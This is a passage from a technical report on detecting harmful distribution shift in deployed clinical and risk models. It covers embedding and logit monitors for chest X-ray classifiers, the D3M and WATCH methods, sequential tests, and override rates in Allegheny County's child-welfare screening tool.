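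The metadata showed that the share of X-rays taken from front to back had risen from under 20% to over 40% by mid-2020. Hospitals often take this view with a portable machine at the bedside, and it makes the heart look larger. By counting X-ray views, staff could have identified heart size as the finding to check, which they could not have done from the 1,024-number embeddings.

Merkow and colleagues also applied the Ontario team's p-value method to the Boston images. It repeatedly crossed the 0.05 line when nothing substantial had changed. As with the bank's slightly larger share of men, large samples can make a trivial difference statistically significant. Daily testing adds to the problem, since a 5% false alarm rate means about 18 alarms a year in a stable hospital. Their own score measures the size of the difference instead, and subtracts the distance that chance produces between two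 samples from the reference window. (Several of the researchers work for Microsoft and have applied for a patent on the method.)

Any choice of window involves a trade-off between delay and noise. A 15-day window reacted faster than a 30-day one but gave noisier scores, while a 45-day window reacted more slowly and gave less noisy scores. The pandemic interrupted X-rays at one outpatient operating room for 50 days, so there were no images to monitor.

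### Embedding monitors in hospitals since then

Newer work has brought embedding monitors closer to routine use but added little evidence that they predict errors. Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, installed a monitoring platform at two National Health Service trusts in Britain and ran it on past chest X-rays. At one trust, it flagged 78 of 898 images as having unusual embeddings. About 90% of the flagged images had an image-quality problem, such as a badly positioned patient, or showed an implant or other device.

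That could help a radiology department decide which X-rays to repeat. But the number flagged doesn't measure drift, because the researchers set the threshold so that slightly under a tenth of the images would exceed it. They did not measure the accuracy of the two commercial AI products they monitored. At the other trust, the platform deleted the raw monitoring data after 30 days, before anyone had extracted them.

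The Mayo Clinic, which has put 17 of its own imaging algorithms into clinical use, relies on simpler checks. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes tracking how often each algorithm runs, scanner settings, patient demographics and user complaints, and does not mention embeddings. Weekly run counts for two algorithms dropped to zero. In one case, someone had changed the label on a type of scan, so the images no longer reached the algorithm and an embedding test on its inputs would have had nothing to compare.

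## A 2026 experiment on alarms that do not mean harm

At Trillium, the embedding alarm showed that the X-rays had changed but could not show whether the classifier had become less accurate. In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* (October 2026), Badea, Rotaru and colleagues studied this problem by making changes whose effect on a classifier they already knew, including some that could not affect its answers, and checking which monitors raised an alarm.

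For any shift, they ask whether the inputs changed in a way a test can detect, whether the change affected anything the classifier uses, and whether a stated measure of performance got worse.

Other researchers had already separated detectable change from harm. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, argued that a monitor should ignore benign shifts and warn only when a measure chosen by the user worsens beyond a set tolerance. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, want hospitals to run two tests, one for drift and one for whether M_old − M_new is greater than τ, where M is a measure of performance and τ is the largest loss the hospital will tolerate. Measuring M on new patients requires outcomes, but checking whether a change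 touches what the classifier uses requires only the model and its inputs.

### The set-up

Badea and colleagues tested two public chest X-ray classifiers, without retraining them, on X-rays from a dataset that neither had been trained on. Both classifiers use the DenseNet-121 architecture, but other researchers had trained one on the CheXpert dataset and the other on MIMIC-CXR. The team scored the classifiers on five findings, including fluid around the lungs and an enlarged heart. Each classifier converts an X-ray into an embedding of 1,024 numbers, and its last layer turns the embedding into a *logit*, or raw score, for each finding.

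They altered 2,000 X-rays in ten ways, each at three strengths, for a total of 30 alterations. For example, they rotated the images by 3, 7 or 12 degrees, or covered the central 5, 10 or 20% of the image. They had every X-ray with and without the alteration, so any difference in the Brier score came from the alteration.

They raised alarms with a permutation test that compared 200 altered X-rays with 200 reference X-rays. The test used an approximation of MMD, the distance measure from the Ontario study. One version compared embeddings compressed to 64 numbers, and the other compared the five logits. On unaltered X-rays, each version raised one or two false alarms in 30 trials per classifier, about what a 5% threshold should produce.

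### Moving an embedding without changing the answer

Suppose an embedding has only two numbers and the last layer uses the first as the logit. An X-ray with the embedding (1, 2) then has a logit of 1, which corresponds to a probability of 73%. Adding (0, 3) moves the embedding to (1, 5) but leaves the logit at 1. Adding (0.5, 0) instead moves the embedding to (1.5, 2), which raises the logit to 1.5 and the probability to 82%. The first shift is six times as long as the second, so a test on embeddings will usually detect it more easily, even though it leaves the probability unchanged.

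The layer can also ignore a combination of coordinates. If it adds the two numbers together, a move of (1, −1) makes no difference. In general, a linear last layer computes

z = Wh + b

where h is the embedding, z the logits, W a table of weights and b a list of constants. If a shift δ satisfies Wδ = 0, then W(h + δ) + b = Wh + b, and every logit and probability stays the same. All the shifts with this property make up the *null space* of W. In these classifiers, the five logits respond to only five independent directions, so the other 1,019 of the 1,024 have no effect on them.

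Cook, Zare and Gader (2020), in *Outlier Detection through Null Space Analysis of Neural Networks*, pointed out that any layer with fewer outputs than inputs has directions along which its input can shift by any amount without changing its output. In their example, the network cannot distinguish an image covered in noise from the original.

To construct inert changes, Badea and colleagues took v, the direction in which the reference embeddings vary most, and subtracted the part that the last layer reads:

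v_null = v − Wᵀ(WWᵀ)⁺Wv

The ⁺ means a generalised inverse. For the layer that adds two numbers, the direction v = (3, 1) has a readable part of (2, 2), and subtracting it leaves (1, −1). The researchers shifted all the embeddings along the resulting direction by three distances in each classifier, which gave six inert changes. In the strictest version of the test, the classifiers' outputs, 18 in total, stayed the same except for rounding errors of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴.

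The embedding test raised an alarm for all six inert changes, and the logit test raised none. The inert shifts were fairly large but within the range the altered X-rays produced. Within each classifier, their MMD values ranked between the 60th and 97th percentiles of the 30 image changes. But the embedding test missed all six shifts when the researchers chose inert directions that the compression to 64 numbers discards.

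Checking W also showed that seven of the 18 outputs, including those for nodules and hernias, had weights so close to zero that their values never changed. A hospital that monitored those outputs would never get an alarm from them.

### Why an inert change can still matter

The inert changes were harmless because the researchers edited the embeddings without changing the patients' diagnoses. In a hospital, embeddings shift because the patients or the images have changed, and the correct answers may have changed too. If a new lung disease shifted embeddings only in directions that the last layer ignores, the classifier would give the same answers as before, and some could now be wrong.

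Research on recognising unfamiliar images suggests that this is a realistic concern. In *ViM*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2022) note that the null-space part of an embedding has no effect on classification but helps to identify images unlike the training data. A score based on how much of the embedding lies in the null space separated photographs of textures from a classifier's usual images with an AUROC of 0.955. *FEVER-OOD* (2024) explains that if an unfamiliar input's embedding differs from a familiar input's only in the null space, any score computed from the logits is identical for both, so output monitoring cannot distinguish them. An embedding alarm is therefore a good reason to look at the images, even when the logits are steady.

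### What happened with the altered X-rays

Applying the 30 image changes to each of the two classifiers gave 60 cases. The embedding test raised an alarm in 58 of them (97%) and the logit test in 31 (52%). With a stricter threshold of 1%, the rates were 90% and 42%.

Many of these alarms came without any loss of calibration. Calibration improved in 22 of the 60 cases. The embedding test raised an alarm in all but two of the 60, so it must have raised one in at least 20 of those 22.

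The null-space argument may explain part of the difference between the two tests. For a typical image change, about 13% of the squared movement of the embeddings was in the five directions that affect the logits, and the other 87% had no effect on them. Random movement would put only 5/1,024, or 0.5%, in those five directions, so alterations such as blur and noise affect the logits much more than random movement of the same size would.

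The logit test can miss changes in a model's answers. Badea and colleagues also made changes designed to affect the outputs by raising all five logits by 0.25, 0.5 or 1. The logit test detected half of these changes, while the embedding test detected 83%.

Tests on inputs can also miss a real drop in performance. In the mental-health simulation from *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, precision fell from 0.78 to below 0.70, but tests on 22 input features produced only sporadic alerts that did not follow the amount of drift.

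### Which signal predicted the loss

An alarm threshold reduces a signal to yes or no, so the researchers also tested whether the size of a signal predicts the size of the loss. They fitted a line relating the signal to the Brier loss for nine of the ten kinds of alteration in one classifier, then used it to predict the loss for the tenth kind in the other classifier. The baseline prediction was the average loss across those nine kinds.

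The shift in mean predicted probability gave the best predictions of Brier loss, with an average error of 0.0068 against 0.0148 for the baseline. For comparison, the classifiers' Brier score on unaltered X-rays was 0.056. The two embedding signals had errors of 0.0153 and 0.0164, so they were no better than the baseline.

The ranking reversed for AUROC and F1, which combines precision and recall at a fixed threshold. The table gives each signal's error divided by the baseline's, so a number below 1 means a smaller error.

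| Signal | Brier loss | AUROC loss | F1 loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift in mean probability | 0.46 | 1.63 | 1.74 |
| Shift in mean logit | 0.71 | 0.93 | 1.09 |
| MMD on probabilities | 0.85 | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| Shift in mean embedding | 1.04 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| MMD on embeddings | 1.11 | 0.57 | 0.61 |

Badea and colleagues suggest monitoring probabilities when the operator cares about probabilistic accuracy, and keeping embedding signals as candidates when ranking or thresholded decisions matter more. The case for embeddings looks weak, because MMD on probabilities predicted AUROC loss almost as well as MMD on embeddings and beat the baseline on every measure in the study. The researchers also ran no significance tests on the AUROC and F1 results. It is clearer that the mean probability is a poor guide to ranking, since raising every patient's probability by the same amount leaves the AUROC unchanged.

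### The link between mean probability and the Brier score

The success of mean probability is partly built into the Brier score. Let p be a patient's original predicted probability, d the change in it, and y the outcome, which is 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 otherwise. The patient's Brier score changes by

(p + d − y)² − (p − y)² = d² + 2d(p − y)

The d² part does not depend on the outcome. Suppose every probability rises by the same d, and the average prediction matched the share of patients with the disease before the shift. Then p − y averaged zero, and the Brier score worsens by exactly d². A rise of ten percentage points therefore adds 0.01 to the score, whichever patients are ill. In the experiment, the shift in mean probability accounted for 97% of the variation in Brier loss but only 40% of the variation in AUROC loss.

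The other term still depends on outcomes. If the original predictions were five points too low on average, the same ten-point rise leaves the Brier score unchanged, because 0.01 + 2 × 0.1 × (−0.05) = 0.

The link was probably also closer in this experiment than it would be in a hospital, because the researchers compared the same patients before and after each alteration, which kept the share with each disease the same. If a hospital began to see a larger share of ill patients, mean probability should rise, and a monitor that treats the rise as a sign of Brier loss could raise a false alarm.

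### How far the results extend

Before the experiment, Badea and colleagues had set a minimum average AUROC of 0.75 for the classifiers. Both fell short, scoring 0.733 and 0.714. The plan did not cover what to do if both failed, so the researchers kept them, disclosed the decision and narrowed their claims. The null-space result holds for a classifier of any quality, but the signals might rank differently with a better one.

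They also tried a method from Amoukou and other researchers that uses a second model to estimate errors. Their version of that model explained only 6 to 8% of the variation in errors, so its poor results are not good evidence against the method.

The researchers repeated the experiment with two other networks, ConvNeXtV2-Atto and MobileViT-XS, to see whether the findings depended on the architecture. The networks reached AUROCs of 0.765 and 0.772, respectively. The embedding test again detected all six inert changes, and the logit test detected none. When the researchers instead raised the logits, the logit test detected all four of the larger changes, which also worsened the Brier score, but the embedding test missed all six logit changes. An embedding monitor can therefore raise alarms about changes that do not affect the answers and miss changes that affect all of them.

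The replication also weakened a main finding, that embeddings do not predict Brier loss. Mean probability was still the best predictor, with 0.40 times the baseline's error, but the embedding signals also beat the baseline, at 0.54 and 0.59 times. The original finding therefore comes only from the two weaker classifiers. The replication used the same X-rays and alterations, so it can't show which result would hold in another hospital.

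*Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (Guan and Zhou, 2026) provides a test with real scanners, whereas none of the 30 alterations reproduces a particular hospital's equipment. Guan and Zhou applied a tumour classifier to tissue images from two hospitals whose scanners differed from those in the reference data. At both hospitals, MMD on the embeddings was about 25 times its normal level, but the AUROC fell by about 0.25 at one and rose by a few hundredths at the other. Another distance measure was about twice as high at the hospital where the AUROC rose.

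The model's confidence fell at the hospital where AUROC fell and rose at the other. But it fell by only about three percentage points, which gave little indication of how serious the loss in AUROC was. With only two hospitals, the match could be a coincidence.

Nguyen and colleagues found a similar pattern across 14 shifts, seven of which they classed as benign because accuracy fell by less than 4.8 points or improved. MMD raised an alarm essentially every time on five of the seven, including one in which accuracy rose by 9 points. Monitoring confidence produced fewer false alarms than MMD on most of the benign shifts, but it still raised an alarm essentially every time on two of the seven.

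### Which alarm justifies which action

Like Kore and colleagues, Dolin and colleagues propose using a drift alarm to decide when to check performance. But a hospital that monitored only embeddings would not have checked performance after the six logit changes that the embedding test missed in the replication, so it would need to monitor outputs as well.

Badea and colleagues recommend monitoring embeddings, outputs and, once they are known, outcomes, with a different response to each. If embeddings change but outputs do not, they advise checking scanner settings, image processing, the source of the data and whether the right images are reaching the model. They do not consider this enough reason to withdraw a model. They want a hospital to have supporting evidence from outputs or outcomes, or a rule it set in advance, before it sends cases for human review, recalibrates the model or returns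 to an earlier version. For example, if a new scanner triggers an embedding alarm but the predicted probabilities stay steady, the hospital would check the scanner and keep using the classifier. If the share of flagged X-rays also doubled, it could ask radiologists to review the classifier's answers while it waited for confirmed diagnoses.

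## Hospital records: tests built to flag only harmful change

A drift alarm shows that a hospital's data have changed, but someone must then check whether the model is making more mistakes. Several newer methods try to detect the change and judge its harm together, by tracking a measure that should rise when the model becomes unreliable and stay level when a change is harmless.

### Disagreement between versions of a model

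Two models can fit the same training data equally well and still make different predictions for new cases. Suppose both are trained on patients aged 18 to 52 to predict death in hospital. Beyond that age, one extends the risk in a straight line and the other in a steepening curve. They barely differ up to 52, because the data constrain both, but for a patient of 90 one predicts survival and the other death. One of them must be wrong, and the disagreement is visible before the outcome is known.

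Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, built a monitor called D3M on this idea. Its neural network produces a range of plausible scores for each patient, and its official answer is the one with the highest probability averaged over that range. The monitor works as follows:

1. Take a batch of familiar patients on whom the model did not train, say 200.
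2. For each patient, draw one score from the plausible range, convert it to probabilities, and draw an answer at random with those probabilities. One pass through the batch counts as one version of the model.
3. Record the share of patients for whom this version's answer differs from the official one. Do this for 5,000 versions and keep the highest share.
4. Repeat with 1,000 batches of familiar patients. The alarm threshold is the value that only 10% of the highest shares exceed.
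5. In service, calculate the highest share for a batch of new patients, and raise an alarm if it reaches the threshold.

The monitor doesn't need outcomes. Once deployed, it doesn't need the training data either, which helps where privacy rules restrict the storage of patient records. Detectron, an earlier method based on disagreement, does need that data because it retrains models during monitoring.

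D3M's versions differ from one another less than the two models in the age example. As the paper describes the sampling, each patient's answer is drawn separately at random. At a temperature of 1, which Nguyen and colleagues used for their hospital records, the chance that a drawn answer differs from the official one is one minus the model's confidence. For 200 patients at 90% confidence, a typical version disagrees with the official answers on 20, and the most extreme of 5,000 versions disagrees on about 37. At 80% confidence, the numbers are 40 and about 62. D3M at this temperature is therefore in effect a test for lower confidence.

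D3M therefore fails when every version of the model is confidently wrong. If a new infection doesn't show on chest X-rays, all the versions will label the same ill patients healthy, and their disagreement will stay the same. The researchers exclude this case from their theory by assuming no concept shift. They also prove that D3M does little better than chance if the original model is so poor that its versions disagree at least as much on familiar patients as on new ones.

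Disagreement can also rise while the official answers are still right, because the versions that disagree may be wrong. The paper gives a condition under which more disagreement implies more errors. The rise in disagreement must be at least twice the *total variation distance* between the old and new inputs, which is the largest change in the probability of any group of cases. But the cases on which two models disagree are one such group, so the rise can't be larger than that distance, and the condition can never hold. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether D3M ignores harmless changes.

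### What D3M detected

Nguyen and colleagues first tested D3M on three public datasets on which models are known to lose accuracy: data on heart patients from hospitals outside the training data, photographs collected to resemble the CIFAR-10 images, and lymph-node slides from another hospital. The table shows how often D3M raised an alarm.

| New cases in the batch | Heart patients | Photographs | Lymph-node slides |
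|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 38% | 40% | 89% |
| 20 | 25% | 45% | 93% |
| 50 | 69% | 74% | 99% |
| 100 | 93% | 91% | 100% |
| 200 | 99% | 99% | 100% |

With 50 cases, a version of MMD detected the three shifts 27%, 5% and 69% of the time, while Detectron detected them 82%, 83% and 96% of the time. D3M's results also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 33 points across ten runs for 50 heart patients.

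These rates somewhat overstate how well D3M would perform in practice. The researchers counted only runs in which D3M raised false alarms on fewer than 10% of familiar batches, and repeated the experiment until they had ten such runs. A hospital could apply the same check before switching the monitor on. But the researchers also chose the settings that gave the highest detection rate on these shifts, and a hospital has no examples of next year's shift to tune on.

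The hospital test used records of more than 200,000 internal-medicine patients at seven hospitals and a model that predicts death within 14 days. To test a harmless change, the researchers trained the model on patients from before 2018 and monitored it in half-year steps until 2021. The model's performance hardly changed. With a target false-alarm rate of 5%, D3M kept false alarms low compared with the other methods. The monitoring period included the first half of 2020, when the share of patients who died rose to 4.5%, from 3.5% in the previous half-year.

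To test a harmful change, the researchers trained the model on patients aged 18 to 52 and then mixed in patients over 85, who were nearly ten times as likely to die. D3M detected the change, but so did every other method. Because the harmless shift was small and the harmful one was very large, a method that ignored all small shifts would have given the right result in both cases. The photograph results suggest that D3M does more than this, because the photographs differ only subtly from the training images and D3M detected them far more often than MMD did. A better experiment would use a large but harmless change, such as a new scanner whose images look different but are just as easy to read.

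### Finding and repairing harmful shifts in Toronto

*Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) used a detector that responds to any change in a model's outputs, then checked recorded outcomes to find which changes did harm. The study covered 143,049 patients admitted to internal-medicine wards at seven Toronto hospitals between 2010 and August 2020. The model used 91 features, mostly laboratory tests and administrative data, to predict death in hospital within two weeks. The detector applied maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) to the model's predictions. This combination had performed best on artificial shifts.

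It detected shifts towards younger patients and towards patients from nursing homes or other acute-care hospitals, but no shift in the balance of men and women. Two of the most damaging changes were in laboratory testing at one hospital, at different times. After the hospital began to run fewer BNP tests, which help to diagnose heart failure, AUROC fell by 0.26 for patients with diseases of the nervous system. After it began to run fewer D-dimer tests, which help to rule out blood clots, AUROC fell by 0.16 for patients with digestive diseases. An upgrade to a more sensitive troponin test at two other hospitals raised no alarm.

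Models trained at academic hospitals worked at community hospitals, but moving models the other way harmed performance. For patients aged 65 or over, AUROC fell by 0.05. For younger patients, the two measures disagreed. AUROC rose by 0.07, but the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision at every level of recall, fell by 0.26.

The researchers detected no shift when they compared the whole pandemic period with earlier years. Using a 14-day rolling window, they did detect one in April 2020, during Ontario's first lockdown.

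Subasri and colleagues then simulated retraining the model whenever the detector raised an alarm, using records from March 2019 to August 2020. The best version tested 1,000 hospital stays at a time and retrained on the previous 60 days of data, which allowed for delays in recording outcomes. It did better than retraining at fixed intervals. During the pandemic, the retrained model's AUROC was 0.44 higher than an unchanged model's.

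A gain of 0.44 in AUROC is hard to accept. AUROC can't exceed 1, so the unchanged model would have scored at most 0.56, little better than guessing. Yet in the diagnosis groups for which the paper gives results, the model scored between 0.75 and 0.87 on patients from 2019 and 2020. Nguyen and colleagues also saw little or no loss in performance over the same months in a model for nearly the same outcome. Retraining after an alarm may well have helped, but the size of the benefit needs checking. The policy also depends on learning outcomes quickly, because retraining needs them as labels.

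### Limiting false alarms when testing never stops

Any of these monitors will raise a false alarm if a hospital runs it often enough. A test with a 5% false alarm rate, run daily, averages about 18 false alarms a year. If the days are independent, the chance of at least one in the first month is 79%. Splitting the 5% evenly over 365 days allows a rate of only 0.014% per day, which makes real changes much harder to detect.

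*Sequential tests* instead limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however often someone checks. In *WATCH*, Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025) explain the method as a bet against the claim that nothing has changed. A gambler starts with a stake of 1. For each new patient whose outcome has arrived, p is the share of reference cases on which the model made a larger error. If nothing has changed, p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. One way to bet that errors will grow is to multiply the stake by 1.5 − p after each outcome. This factor averages 1 when nothing has changed, so the game is fair. If errors grow and p is 0.25 every time, the stake grows by a quarter each time and passes 100 after 21 patients.

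In a fair game,

P(the stake ever reaches c) ≤ 1/c

If the chance of reaching 100 were above 1%, a gambler who stopped there would expect to leave with more than the original stake, so the game would not be fair. An alarm set at 100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever going off while nothing changes, even if the monitor runs for decades.

Podkopaev and Ramdas apply this kind of guarantee to a performance measure. They calculate an upper limit for the model's error in the reference window, and a lower limit for its current error that stays valid however often an operator checks it. The alarm sounds when the lower limit exceeds the upper one by more than a chosen tolerance. In one of their simulations, 1,000 labelled reference cases left about 2.5 points of uncertainty. With a reference error of 10% and a tolerance of five points, the alarm would sound only when the current error was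 reliably above 17.5%. As a consequence of the guarantee, a rise to 16% would probably never raise an alarm, even though it exceeds the tolerance.

In the experiments with handwritten digits, the test checked for a ten-point rise in the error rate. Shifted and distorted digits consistently raised an alarm, although people would probably find them the easiest to read. Blurred images and images with a zigzag drawn across them did not consistently raise one. The test also works when outcomes arrive late, but the alarm is then late too. Larger losses take fewer cases to detect. For a related test, *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) derives an expected detection delay that shrinks as the rise in average error grows.

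Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, replace the missing outcomes with a second model that predicts the first model's errors. They use labelled reference cases to find a threshold on these predictions that separates large errors from small ones, then track the share of new cases above it, so the second model doesn't need to predict the size of each error. Suppose 10% of reference cases have large errors and the second model flags 10%, but a fifth of its flags are wrong. Wrong flags then make up 2% of all reference cases. If the flagged share later rises to 25%, the method subtracts that 2% and estimates that at least 23% of cases now have large errors.

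That conclusion assumes that false flags still make up at most 2% of cases. If the new patients belong to a group that the second model wrongly flags, all 15 extra percentage points could be false flags. Like any label-free method, this one also cannot detect concept shift when the inputs stay the same.

The researchers tested the assumption on four datasets, including home-equity credit and a health survey. They removed most members of some group from the training data and gradually brought them back in deployment. The second models explained less than 30% of the variation in errors but still flagged between 40% and 90% of the cases with large errors. The share of wrong flags was almost always below 25%, though it sometimes reached 40%. These results are encouraging for groups that were rare in the training data, but less informative about a new disease, for which the second model has no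 errors to learn from.

WATCH needs outcomes but is designed to avoid alarms about harmless changes in the mix of patients. It runs two betting-based tests. The first checks only the inputs, and when it detects a change, WATCH starts weighting the reference cases to match the new mix. The second compares the model's errors with that weighted reference. For a sepsis model, a moderate rise in young adults should be harmless because such patients are well represented in the training data, and the weighting accounts for the change. If many patients are older than any in the training data, no weighting can match them, and the second test starts to accumulate evidence of a change. If a new microbe makes children severely ill, the second test accumulates evidence while the first detects nothing unusual, which points to concept shift.

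On US medical-spending data, a standard betting test raised an alarm about a population change that had made the model's prediction ranges more reliable. WATCH adapted to the change and raised no alarm. For harmful concept shifts in three datasets, with the chance of ever raising a false alarm set at 1%, WATCH needed 116 to 190 labelled cases on average, while the test by Podkopaev and Ramdas needed 537 to 803. Much of that advantage comes from the strict limit on false alarms. When both methods only had to average 20,000 cases before a false alarm, WATCH needed 102 cases on the medical-spending data and the other test needed 111, and there was almost no difference on bicycle rentals.

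Prinster and colleagues later corrected their theory, adding a missing condition on how a shift may depend on past cases. They say the experiments are unaffected. WATCH also tests for change in both directions, so a concept shift that made the errors smaller could raise an alarm. The test by Podkopaev and Ramdas would not flag such a shift.

### What a known change costs the model

*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) points out that D3M, WATCH and the method of Amoukou and colleagues raise alarms but do not connect them to a response. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest and colleagues start from a change that an operator has already seen. They estimate how much the change reduces the model's performance and how much of that loss a repair would recover.

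Whether a change in the inputs is harmful depends on its cause. Suppose a music-streaming service predicts which customers will cancel, and recorded listening falls. More customers will leave if they have lost interest, but not if a fault in the data system has recorded zeros for active listeners. The recorded inputs can look the same in both cases, so the operator needs other evidence, such as a log of failed data links.

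The method then recreates the change on old cases with known outcomes. For example, if a fault leaves a blood test missing for half of this month's patients, the hospital deletes that test from half of its old records and fills the gaps as the live system does. It weights the old patients to resemble the current ones, runs the model, and compares the model's predictions with the known outcomes. The hospital then repeats the process without the deletions to estimate how much fixing the fault would improve the model's performance.

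Leest and colleagues added simulated faults to real datasets whose populations had also changed. The table gives the average error in estimated accuracy, in percentage points, when data were missing.

| Method | Twelve benchmark datasets | Streaming cancellations | Loan defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume accuracy is unchanged | 3.4 | 13.5 | 6.7 |
| Reweight old cases only | 2.6 | 4.9 | 1.8 |
| Recreate the fault only | 2.7 | 12.3 | 5.6 |
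| Do both | 1.7 | 3.0 | 1.5 |

Doing both was best for accuracy and most other measures, but assuming no change gave a smaller error for F1 on the loan data. The researchers also gave the method a list of the faults present. When they left out some of four simultaneous faults, the errors grew.

They then followed the streaming model for 12 weeks with five faults, while outcomes took 37 days to arrive. In week 6, the most conspicuous fault was a failed link that removed many customers' profiles, but repairing it would have gained little. A changed list of payment types mattered more. In week 12, restoring out-of-date listening records would have lowered F1.

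The method missed the sharp drop in performance in week 8, when the cancellation rate nearly doubled from the week before. The drop also occurred without the simulated faults, and the researchers did not establish its cause. Reweighting assumes that similar customers cancel at the same rate as before, so it could not have reproduced a sudden change in their behavior.

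## Child-welfare screening: what override rates reveal

Child-welfare workers, like doctors and loan officers, may know things that a model's inputs leave out, and may reject its mistakes before outcomes are known. Researchers were able to check whether they do because, until February 2019, a software fault showed wrong risk scores to staff on the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania.

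When someone reports to Allegheny County that a child may be in danger, a call screener recommends whether the county should investigate. In August 2016 the county introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which gives each referral a score from 1 to 20. According to the county Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019), the first version estimated the risk that a child would be removed from home within two years if the county investigated, and the risk that someone would report the child again within two years if it did not. Staff saw the highest score across both risks and all the children in the referral. The county therefore had to wait two years for full outcomes, and it could observe only the outcome that matched its decision.

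If a child's removal score was 18 or more, the tool flagged the referral for "mandatory" investigation, but a supervisor could still decline to investigate.

### A fault that staff were not told about

The tool looked up a family's history while the screener was handling the call, and some of these queries wrongly returned zero. A family with several earlier reports could appear to have none, so the errors mostly made scores too low. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022) reports that screeners did not know about the fault, but they could look up the correct records themselves.

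None of the studies explains how the county discovered the fault. In its 2019 account, the county admits that its early quality checks were insufficient and that analysts had to spot unusual inputs by hand. It also describes queries that, during a call, searched tables of completed records while the information was still in temporary tables. That could explain the zeros, although the county doesn't connect the two.

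In surveys during the tool's first seven months, nearly three-quarters of screeners said they occasionally saw a score that seemed inaccurate, and another 11% said they often did. But more than 60% rarely or never searched the records further when a score was high. Some explained that the score already used those records, but the tool's use of them was what had failed.

### Whether staff rejected the wrong scores

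De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the scores staff had seen with scores recalculated from corrected inputs. They excluded referrals without a score and those where the law or an open investigation had already determined the screening decision.

Staff investigated 66% of flagged referrals and overrode the other 34%. They overrode wrong flags more often, at 43%, but the difference could easily be chance. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022), a follow-up with slightly different data, includes only 41 wrongly flagged referrals. With a sample of that size, the 95% range around 43% runs from about 28% to 58%, which includes the overall rate of 34%.

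The follow-up also found hints of the opposite problem. Staff seemed more likely to investigate a wrongly flagged referral than a similar one without the flag, and those investigations seemed less likely to lead to services for the family. This would be *automation bias*, the tendency to follow a system despite available evidence that it is wrong, but 41 cases are too few to confirm it.

Scores that were too low were much more common, and the results for them are clearer. Among referrals with a displayed score of 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and around 30% of the rest. More than half of the families investigated in the first group were then accepted for services, compared with 15% of the others.

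This pattern doesn't prove that staff spotted the errors, because screeners who ignored the score and judged each call on its merits would have produced it too. Staff did pay some attention to the tool, since they investigated 71% of the referrals that deserved a flag, up from 58% before the launch. But the follow-up gives another reason for caution. Among referrals with the same correct score, the odds of an investigation were about 1.7 times as high when the displayed score was too low as when it was right. If staff had only corrected for the error, the odds would have been equal. The families whose scores were too low were probably in more danger than even their correct scores indicated, and Fogliato and colleagues found that the fault had not affected referrals at random. The evidence does show that staff had other information and used it.

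### Why the override rate would have missed the fault

The county required supervisors to justify overrides in writing, and it reviewed them. But its 2019 account does not describe using the override rate as a warning about the tool. The county was more concerned that staff followed only 61% of the flags, and it was considering stronger measures to make them agree more often. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, distinguish correcting single outputs from watching for problems across many cases, and argue that organisations must explicitly assign people to oversight. Allegheny's supervisors could correct single outputs, but the county's account doesn't mention anyone whose job was to look for faults in the pattern of overrides.

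A team watching the override rate would probably still have missed this fault. The researchers treated the whole period after the launch as affected, so the county had no fault-free period to compare against. The fault also removed many flags, and staff can't override a flag that never appears. Investigating a family whose score was too low didn't count as an override, because the first version made no recommendation about unflagged referrals. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026), a proposal for training clinical AI on doctors' overrides, advises monitoring the recommendations that a system has stopped making, which would have suited Allegheny's fault well.

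According to the same records, staff investigated around 30% of the referrals with the lowest displayed scores, an oddly high rate for supposedly low-risk families. When De-Arteaga and colleagues regrouped the referrals by correct score, they found that staff had investigated only a very small fraction of the lowest group. The 30% rate could have prompted someone to compare a few scores with the underlying records.

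### What counts as an override

For the first version of the tool, the override rate was the share of flagged referrals that staff did not investigate. It was 34%, 37% or 39%, depending on which dates and referrals the analysts included. The rate doesn't capture every disagreement. If a screener wanted to dismiss a flagged referral and the supervisor refused, the county investigated and the case counted as agreement.

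The second version, introduced in late 2018, changed which decisions could count as overrides. It recommends investigating when the score is above 17 and a child on the referral is young enough, and recommends no investigation when the score is below 11 and all the children are at least 12. Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues (2019) report in *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* that 24% of referrals fall in the high-risk group and 4% in the low-risk group. The other 72% come with a score but no recommendation.

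Suppose the county receives 1,000 referrals and staff override 94 of the 240 high-risk recommendations. The override rate is 39% if measured against high-risk recommendations and 9.4% if measured against all referrals. Either figure is usable if the definition stays the same, but neither can be compared with a rate from the first version, which set its flags differently.

An override rate is harder to interpret when overrides are defined more loosely. WHYY's *An algorithm that screens for child neglect raises concerns* cites research in which social workers disagreed with Allegheny's scores about a third of the time. A score of 12 isn't a recommendation, so a reader would need to know which decisions the researchers counted as disagreements.

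### How the rate can fall while the model gets worse

Even a well-defined override rate mixes the model's mistakes with its users' habits:

override rate = accuracy × r + error rate × w

Here r is the share of right outputs that users reject, and w is the share of wrong outputs that they reject. The table applies the formula to an invented model. The last column shows wrong outputs that users accept, as a share of all outputs.

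| | Accuracy | r | w | Override rate | Errors accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At launch | 90% | 5% | 30% | 7.5% | 7% |
| Model gets worse | 80% | 5% | 30% | 10% | 14% |
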